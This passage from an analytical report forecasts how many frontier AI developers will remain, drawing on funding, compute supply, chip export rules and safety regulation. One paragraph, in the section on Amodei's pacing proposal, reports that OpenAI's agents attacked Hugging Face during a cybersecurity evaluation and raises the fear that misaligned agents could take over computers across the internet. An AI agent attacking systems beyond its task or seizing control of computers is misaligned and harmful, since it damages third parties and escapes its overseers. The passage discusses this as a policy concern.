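Lee's forecast for China looks more accurate on Epoch AI's index. In mid-June, Alibaba, one of the three Chinese companies he named, had the highest-scoring Chinese model, half a point ahead of Z AI. That ranking doesn't include Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out a month later.

A forecast that copied the top four from the November 2024 ranking would have been as accurate as Lee's was for the United States, and would have included every company on Cahn's list except Meta.

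Four of the forecasts underestimated how many developers could reach the frontier or return to it. Cahn and Lee overlooked Chinese startups that later did well, Kan and colleagues wrote off a company that then recovered, and *The Warring States Period* predicted too few challengers. Gil erred in the other direction by including Microsoft and Mistral. A forecaster who starts from today's leaders should probably add a developer or two to account for entries and returns, at least while investors remain as willing to fund them as they have been.

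### Exits that a funding boom may have postponed

Investors put more than $200 billion into AI companies in 2025, half of all funding for technology companies, according to S&P Global. A developer that fell behind could often raise enough for another attempt, and some of the companies counted here as survivors might have exited without this funding. The observed exit rate is therefore probably lower than it would be in a year when investors are more cautious. S&P Global expects more acqui-hires and hollowed-out labs because the leading developers have committed to spending several times their most optimistic revenue forecasts.

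The boom may also have brought some exits forward. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could afford to hire away whole teams in 2024, and the founders they hired might have kept their companies going longer if the offers had been worse. It isn't obvious which effect was larger.

The record contains even less information about mergers. No two frontier developers with different owners merged between 2023 and 2026. But if such mergers happened at random, once every sixteen months on average, a four-year period would pass without one about 5 per cent of the time. The absence of mergers therefore rules out only rates higher than one every sixteen months.

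These years also cannot show whether developers tend to fail separately or together. If a funding crash happens in one year out of ten, as in the earlier example, there is a 66 per cent chance of seeing none in four years. The record would then look much like one in which crashes never happen.

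## A funding downturn as a trigger

The exits since 2023 happened while investors had plenty of money for AI. If investors withdrew, several developers could run short of cash in the same year. A developer orders computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell, so its largest bills keep arriving after the funding stops. The quickest way to save money is to do less research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models. A developer that made deep cuts to its research would fall behind even if it never went bankrupt.

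A funding downturn might also reduce a developer's sales. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over*, describes startups that build products on the big developers' models, and some of these startups lose money on every customer. The startups pay for the models partly with investors' money, so a downturn would leave them with less to spend on models.

In a funding downturn, companies with profits from other businesses could hire a struggling developer's staff, take over its computing contracts or buy its data centres. Some of the most likely buyers are the developer's suppliers. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each would lose a large customer if Anthropic failed, so each has a reason to ease its payments, lend it money or buy it. If Google bought Anthropic, two of the three leading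 developers would combine. Microsoft's own models are little used, so if it were the buyer, the number of frontier developers would stay about the same, but Anthropic would be less independent.

### Being wrong by a year

Dario Amodei described the risk of ordering too much computing power in the February 2026 interview in which he predicted three or four developers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was heading for about $10 billion in 2026. Two more years of such growth would take it to $1 trillion. Since a data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, Anthropic could in theory have started ordering $1 trillion of computing power a year. Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). He said the same would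 happen if his growth forecast was off by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Two years of fivefold growth would take revenue to only $250 billion.

A smaller, hypothetical example shows how the cash runs out. A developer has $40 billion in cash and $50 billion in annual revenue, which it expects to double in each of the next two years. It signs contracts for $80 billion of computing power in the first year and $150 billion in the second, and has other costs of $10 billion a year. In the last column, it orders only $50 billion of computing power in the first year and $80 billion in the second.

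| $ billion | Revenue on time | Revenue a year late | A year late, smaller order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Revenue, year 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Costs, year 1 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| **Cash after year 1** | **50** | **0** | **30** |
| Revenue, year 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Costs, year 2 | 160 | 160 | 90 |
| **Cash after year 2** | **90** | **−60** | **40** |

In the middle column, the developer's revenue still doubles in the second year, but it needs another $60 billion from investors just after missing its forecast. It might get the money in a boom, but in a downturn it would probably have to sell itself or renegotiate its contracts.

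A developer that orders less compute is safe if revenue is late, but if demand arrives on time it would have to turn customers away, and they might go to a rival. Amodei accepts that risk. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He has also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. The number of developers could fall in a bust, which would remove those that ordered too much, or in a continued boom, which would take customers from those that ordered too little.

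### The funding position in December 2026

Anthropic has more protection against a downturn than the other independent developers. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reported raising about $91.6 billion from the share sale, before fees. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand. The three sums total about $249 billion.

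Anthropic's reported loss looks much worse than its cash position. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.24 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Most of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes Anthropic had issued to investors rose in value with the company. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

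Anthropic has agreed to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, which is more than it has in cash. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Together with its existing cash, that would cover the commitments due by then and leave about $85 billion, or $20 billion a year, for all other costs. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money before 2031 unless it raised more or renegotiated its contracts.

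Such a fall is possible because customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments.

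Price competition could hurt Anthropic even if it kept all its customers. Its revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half exceeded its computing costs by about $4.2 billion. If prices had been 26 per cent lower and usage the same, it would have had nothing left to pay its staff. Rolfes estimated that prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, so a cut of that size is easy to imagine, although lower prices would also increase usage. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it might have to cut its prices.

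OpenAI is more exposed. It raised $122 billion in March and in September sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, it cut its target to at most $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion, and postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors paid in $11 billion on 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). In early December OpenAI was still seeking the rest.

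*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites Financial Times figures that put OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. At that rate, the full $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses, though the cash would last somewhat longer because the loss includes share-based pay. It is unclear how much of the March money remains, and most of Amazon's commitment to OpenAI was conditional.

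OpenAI is also counting on very fast growth. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Its annualised revenue grew by 77 per cent in the year to September. If revenue grew at that rate in 2027, it would reach $62 billion, $43 billion less than the forecast. The Information reported in July that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. OpenAI points out that its annualised sales to businesses have doubled and that nearly 100 million customers now pay for its products.

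*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI shares had fallen by the end of November and that one investor told the Financial Times the "air has come out of the bubble." But investors had just funded the largest stock market listing on record, and on 2 December Anthropic's shares closed about 35 per cent above their offer price. It looks more as if investors were choosing between developers than abandoning the industry. Such choices could reduce the number of developers even without a crash.

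Smaller developers have much less money. The July funding figures in *The Warring States Period* total about $13 billion for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot combined, less than the $18 billion or more projected for one of the largest training runs in 2030. But these developers train models cheaply, and a company with few long-term computing contracts can shrink without going bankrupt.

### Which developers a downturn would spare

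Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, expects that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough steady cash to keep replacing their chips after a crash. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, he regards OpenAI and Anthropic as junior partners of the hyperscalers that supply them. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* likewise argues that wealthy companies can absorb short-term losses, and that cloud providers gain from AI developers' growing need for computing power.

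The list should probably also include Anthropic and SpaceX. Anthropic's $249 billion would last through a short downturn, and SpaceX raised $75 billion from its own listing in June. Anthropic also doesn't depend on one hyperscaler, since it buys computing power from at least four large companies.

Google, Amazon and Meta can afford to train frontier models through a crash, but they too may cut back if their shareholders object to the spending. Cloud providers would also be losing some of their largest customers. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed writes in Fortune (2026) that investors were reassured "until recently" because big technology companies were paying for much of the boom out of profits. If those companies borrow more, they will be less able to buy failing rivals.

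The earlier example of a crash year gave every developer the same 55 per cent chance of exit. A more realistic version would give Google a much lower chance, and OpenAI a higher chance than Anthropic. The number of leading developers might then fall only from three to two, with most exits among smaller companies.

### The railway comparison

Tom Wheeler, a former US telecommunications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like the railway busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The United States had three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Annual spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million, nearly 5 per cent of the economy.

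Kshirsagar's account of what followed earlier crashes supports Wheeler's warning. After the Panic of 1873 the American railway industry consolidated, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track mileage. J.P. Morgan's syndicate combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. Regional monopolies emerged after Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and a handful of large carriers controlled American broadband within a few years of the telecoms crash of 2000.

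The railways took about thirty years to become that concentrated, and telecoms about five. If AI followed the railways, little of the effect would be visible by 2030. But AI may consolidate faster. A bankrupt railway can keep running trains on the same track while its creditors argue, but an AI developer that stops research for a year has an outdated model. Its best researchers can also leave before a court decides who owns the company.

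Kshirsagar's main disagreement with the historical comparison is that an AI bust would leave behind less durable infrastructure. Railway track and power stations lasted for decades, and internet companies grew by using fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s. The original investors lost money, but farms, factories and websites benefited from the cheap infrastructure. He argues that AI chips last only one to three years because they wear out and better ones replace them.

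He also thinks the owners of AI infrastructure can keep more of the gains than railway owners could. Railways did not run farms, but Microsoft and Google sell software that competes with their customers' products, and can see from customers' use of their models which products are succeeding. If this lets hyperscalers earn enough to cover their investments, there may be no bust, but the industry could still become concentrated.

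Kshirsagar and Wheeler largely agree on the number of developers. Kshirsagar's argument implies a worse outlook for newcomers, because they could not count on buying useful equipment cheaply after a crash.

### Could a bust let newcomers in?

Kshirsagar says that a data centre full of two-year-old Nvidia H100 chips would be "comparatively worthless" in a 2027 crash. That seems too strong. Suppose a newcomer bought 10,000 H100s and got 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second from each, about 40 per cent of their maximum. It could complete a training run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 17 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take the same chips about four years. Second-hand chips could therefore help a newcomer follow the frontier at some distance, but it would need many more of them to compete for the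 lead.

A data centre's buildings may be worth more than its chips, because the power connection and cooling equipment last through several generations of chips. Suppliers of such equipment were struggling to meet demand in late 2025. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt site could avoid waiting for the equipment, though it would still have to pay for new chips.

Falling training costs could help too. Kshirsagar accepts that large gains in software efficiency might remove the hyperscalers' hardware advantage, though the hyperscalers would still control the products through which many customers use AI. He also suggests that research on open-weight models could remain useful after this boom, as fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com boom.

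Equipment becomes cheap when investors are least willing to finance new companies, so the buyers with cash would mostly be the large companies that had survived. *After the AI Crash (2026)*, a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress address this by turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud and paying for research that companies had stopped funding. The cloud would help new developers only if the government kept buying chips for it and let outsiders use enough of them for large training runs.

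### The argument over bailouts

Governments could also try to stop developers from failing. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, but backed away from the idea after public criticism. Weeks later the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession."

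Matthew Scherer argues against a rescue in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He expects companies to ask for open support, such as loan guarantees and share purchases, or less visible help, such as relief from taxes and legal obligations. He contends that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, that its collapse would not spread through the financial system as a bank's would, and that governments could deal with the damage better in other ways. He adds that a rescue would encourage companies to take excessive risks again.

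The claim about strategic importance is the weakest, because a government that wants to keep the technology does not have to save the company. Another developer could take on its models and staff. OpenAI's engineers did use GPT-6 Cyber to develop 948 ways of attacking the Linux operating system, according to Deutscher, and most governments would consider that ability important.

The comparison with banks is stronger, although Scherer's own figures show that a crash would still hurt the economy. American shares were worth more than twice the country's annual output in early 2026, and about 60 per cent of Americans owned some. Their losses could reduce spending across the economy even if no banks failed. A government could respond by supporting households, which would not help developers stay in business.

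A bailout might not preserve the number of developers either. In 2008 the US authorities rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns by helping JPMorgan Chase buy it. A similar rescue of an AI developer could protect its creditors and still leave one fewer independent company. Guaranteeing loans for data centres would keep more developers in business, but those with the largest building plans would benefit most.

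## Scarce computing power as a trigger

Even a well-funded developer can fail to get enough computing power, because suppliers cannot build chips, data centres and power stations as fast as AI companies raise money. When supply is short, the developers that earn the most from each chip can outbid the others. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects such bidding to give OpenAI and Anthropic most of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028.

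Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. He advises leading labs, hyperscalers, hedge funds and chip companies, according to Latent.Space's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the $200B AI CapEx, Chip Wars* (2026). This work probably gives him better information than most outsiders have, but some of his clients benefit when investors believe computing power is scarce.

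### Patel's forecast

Dylan Patel gave his figures in *Dylan Patel – Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). He measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and he expected each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year.

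| Year | New AI capacity worldwide | Share going to OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 gigawatts | about 30% |
| 2027 | 50 gigawatts | 40 to 50% |
| 2028 | about 70 gigawatts | 70 to 80% in his most aggressive case |

Patel treats a developer as "controlling" the computing power it uses, whether or not it owns it. He counts capacity that the two developers rent, as well as Amazon's own servers when they run Anthropic's models for Amazon's cloud customers. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also notes that a developer may be unable to switch capacity that serves a cloud provider's customers to its own research.

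By a rough calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic would need about 55 per cent of the AI capacity added in 2028 to have half of the world's computing power at the end of that year, as the forecast requires. If their share of new capacity stayed at 45 per cent, the figure used here for 2027, they would have about 43 per cent of the total. The calculation starts from the estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which imply that the world had about 18 gigawatts of working AI capacity at the end of 2025, of which the two developers used 3.3. It adds Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027 and assumes that each year's chips do twice as much work per watt as the previous year's.

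### From revenue to computing power and back

Patel thinks their share will keep rising because revenue and computing power reinforce each other. A megawatt of capacity costs a developer about $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. It can spend the difference on training a better model that customers will pay more for, and then outbid its rivals for the next data centre. A rival that earns only $20 million from a megawatt would do better to rent it to Anthropic for $25 million. SpaceX has already rented out capacity at similar prices.

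Anthropic's accounts support the first step. In the first half of 2026, it took in nearly seven dollars for every dollar of computing it used to serve customers.

The later steps are less certain. Almost anyone can now profit from a megawatt that costs $15 million by running an open-weight model such as Kimi, so Patel thinks the two leaders would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 per cent of new capacity. Chip and memory makers would also raise their prices, leaving the leaders less to reinvest. A developer that holds back its best model for safety reasons also gives up some of the revenue that lets it outbid others.

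Patel calls Meta and SpaceX "the only plausible #3" because they are building capacity without waiting for customers. Google is an odd omission because it owns more AI computing power than any other company, but Patel was among those who dismissed it in August.

### Epoch AI's estimates of who uses computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, including what they rented. The estimates are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

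| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Computing power was not yet concentrated in two developers. Based on the medians, the effective number of developers among these five was about 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, and all five probably used less than half. Other chips ran recommendation systems, open-weight models and AI for fields such as biology.

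The trend gives Patel's forecast more support. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power, and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples, have about 80 per cent after five years. If they started at the end of 2025, they would pass half in early 2029, a few months after Patel's date. Epoch AI warns that the data are too thin to establish a stable trend, and that the leaders' growth must slow once they use most of the supply, unless spending on AI infrastructure more than doubles every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

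Growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the two leaders kept quadrupling their capacity anyway, they would take a larger share of each year's output and reach half of the total computing power sooner.

### Why money alone does not secure computing power

Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, seems to be growing faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). Better chips and software ease the shortage somewhat. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Even so, the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in early 2026.

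Developers reserve most AI capacity before it is built, so even a well-funded newcomer has less chance to outbid them than it would in an ordinary shortage. A cloud company that wants to build a data centre usually has to find a customer first and show the signed contract to its lenders. Lenders will more readily accept a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic than one with a startup that has no revenue. Patel bases his figure of 40 to 50 per cent for 2027 on contracts that the two developers have already signed, so a startup that raised $20 billion tomorrow would be bidding for the remaining capacity.

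Chip makers cannot quickly expand output enough to fill every order, so they must choose among customers. Advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depend on mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced machines in 2030. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that an extra $6 billion of factories and equipment would produce another gigawatt of chips every year, a small sum compared with the revenue from those chips. Dylan Patel agreed that more money would help, but said that the suppliers furthest from the AI companies in the supply chain react slowly, and he did not expect them to speed up much in the next two years.

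Electricity causes similar delays. Developers need power stations and buildings before the chips arrive, and some people have bought gas turbines just to resell them to data centres that cannot open without one. Patel also mentions bans or moratoriums on data centres in New York and Texas. A ban on new sites would help any developer that already has a large site with a grid connection, because newcomers could not build competing sites there.

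### How quickly a gap opens

Suppose two developers start with the same amount of computing power. One triples its capacity every year, and the other doubles it.

| Years | Faster developer | Slower developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 5.1 |

The ratio of the faster developer's computing power to the slower one's grows by half each year, so after four years it is 1.5⁴, or about five. The slower developer then has as much as the faster one had about 18 months earlier.

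A fivefold gap in computing power would not push the slower developer out under the rule that a frontier model needs more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. If both developers started with equal computing power and spent the same fraction of it on their largest run, the slower one would take nearly six years to fall below that threshold. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much computing power as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and from that starting point the slower developer would fall below the threshold in about three years.

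### The US rule on remote access to chips

Chinese developers' shortage is partly a result of American policy. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies made up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

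A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on shipping chips.

The limit is low for a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", totalled across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier example of second-hand chips, they would take more than seven months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's and about 52 years to complete one the size of Grok 4's. Data centres that already provide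 Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though it exempts many shipments to American companies there.

Moonshot was short of chips even before the rule. It stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who say Moonshot now expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. At Epoch AI's long-run rate, the frontier moves 7 points in six months and 14 in a year. Moonshot might then count as a frontier developer only right after each release.

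Z AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These expectations date from the first week of the rule, and officials could still grant licences. The rule may also help American developers directly. Data centres in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November.

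China's own chip factories might eventually fill the gap. Patel expects them to supply only 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2028, but he thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, including some foreign chips. He considers that equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. If he is right, Chinese developers could fall behind for two or three years and then return, so a count at the end of 2028 might exclude companies that would be back by 2030.

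### Whether rivals can manage with less

Patel's own figures are the best evidence against the two-developer forecast. He estimates that the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance's, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, and that Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 3 points behind the leading model in July.

Patel says developers use only about a tenth of their computing power to build the models they release. Half goes to research and the rest to serving customers. He says Anthropic's initial training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A small developer might have enough computing power for such a run, but not for as many experiments beforehand. Patel expects computing power to matter more once AI systems can do much of the research themselves.

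More efficient algorithms help followers, but the leaders can use most of them too. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third of its previous level each year for both developers in the example above, the gap in compute after four years would still be fivefold, but the slower developer would be about nine months behind instead of 18.

Followers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model, and OpenAI and Anthropic are getting better at preventing distillation. Their safeguards partly caused GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the safeguards and the chip rule as a combined pressure on Chinese developers. Z AI has so far responded with GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs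 like one with two to three trillion.

Custom chips reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter shipments had more computing power than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The TPUs help Google stay at the frontier, but many of them will go to Anthropic, and OpenAI is designing its own chips. A startup without a chip programme gains much less.

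Suppliers have a stronger reason to keep several developers in business. A cloud company with only two large customers would have little bargaining power, and Google, Meta and Amazon also want computing power for their own models. Patel himself doubts that they would sell enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to take 70 to 80 per cent of new capacity. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang is financing smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world", according to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. Still, suppliers give up revenue if they turn away the highest bidder.

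### What would refute the forecast

Patel's forecast will be wrong if OpenAI and Anthropic together use less than half of the world's working AI computing power on 31 December 2028. Epoch AI's estimates could settle the question unless the result is close, because a developer's total can change by 10 to 25 per cent depending on how Epoch counts cloud-hosted models.

An earlier sign will come at the end of 2027. If the two developers have taken only 30 per cent of that year's new capacity, as they did in 2026, they will need about 60 per cent of the capacity added in 2028 to reach half of the total.

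Patel could also be right about computing power without the frontier shrinking to two developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's AI chips at the end of 2028 but Google, Meta or Moonshot has a model within five points of the best one, then that share of chips will not have been enough to shut out the others.

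## Regulation, safety agreements and government action as triggers

The US rule on remote access to chips deliberately holds back Chinese developers. Governments could also reduce the number of developers by accident, if small companies can't afford to comply with safety laws. Developers could reduce their own number by agreeing to slow down or merge, and a government could take over the leading projects. Competition law makes some of these outcomes less likely because it restricts mergers and agreements between rivals.

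### Compliance costs and licences

A rule that costs every developer the same amount favours the largest, which can spread the cost over more revenue. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, gives the example of Colorado and Utah, whose disclosure rules differ enough to require separate compliance processes. This costs startups relatively more, although the newsletter found no clear case where obeying one state's AI law meant breaking another's.

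Laws and proposals aimed at frontier models mostly spare small companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York limited its proposals to the largest frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require only the top labs to undergo independent audits, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

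The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is lower and has no revenue test, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came fairly close to the frontier without reaching that threshold.

A company that does reach the frontier has to comply, but compliance would reduce the number of developers only if it were very expensive. In the earlier Cournot example, with S at $800 billion and one $18 billion training run a year, the market supports five developers. The fifth leaves only if annual fixed costs exceed $800 billion / 36, or about $22.2 billion. Compliance would therefore have to cost each developer more than $4 billion a year to push the fifth out. Audits and paperwork are very unlikely to cost that much.

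Delays could hurt developers more than fees. Anthropic has sent American lawmakers a draft bill on dangerous models, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based largely on reporting by The Information. The bill would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of models that could cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. It would also require developers to undergo independent safety assessments at least twice a year.

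Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Chow found that leading models can lose their popularity within weeks, so a month's delay could use up much of the period when a model sells best. If every rival waits the same month, none loses its place, but a new developer with few compliance staff might wait longer, and a developer abroad might not wait at all.

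Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both policies would raise legal costs. Liability might reduce the number of developers more than any filing requirement would, since a single large court judgment could bankrupt a company without a rich owner.

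### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026 the head of one of the leading developers argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could take over computers across the entire internet.

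His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
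3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making models safe.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader control over the pace of progress. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That would be a deliberate withdrawal by the company that ranked first on the Intelligence Index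 in November.

A slower pace would probably keep more developers competing at the frontier, at least at first. An agreement that stopped the leaders from escalating their spending would hold down fixed costs, which limit the number of firms in a market according to Sutton's theory. It would also give followers time to catch up. If the leaders slowed from 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index to 7, and developers of open-weight models kept improving by 14, the average gap of 8 points between the two groups would close in about 14 months.

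In practice the gap would close more slowly, because followers learn partly by imitating the leaders' models. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips while the leaders slow down, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to use the extra time. His plan could therefore preserve rivals in the United States and hold back those in China.

### Cooperation between the three leaders

Two days after the weekend when Amodei published his first essay, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks. The three companies plan to set up an American industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support evaluators working inside the companies and help create an incident-reporting system. Huxiu reports that the companies disagree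 over whether the body should test models itself or leave that to independent organisations.

On 29 September, the White House organised a broader agreement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight signed by six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House meeting, and reports that officials were considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord on those terms would do little to change how many developers can compete.

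### Limits on capability

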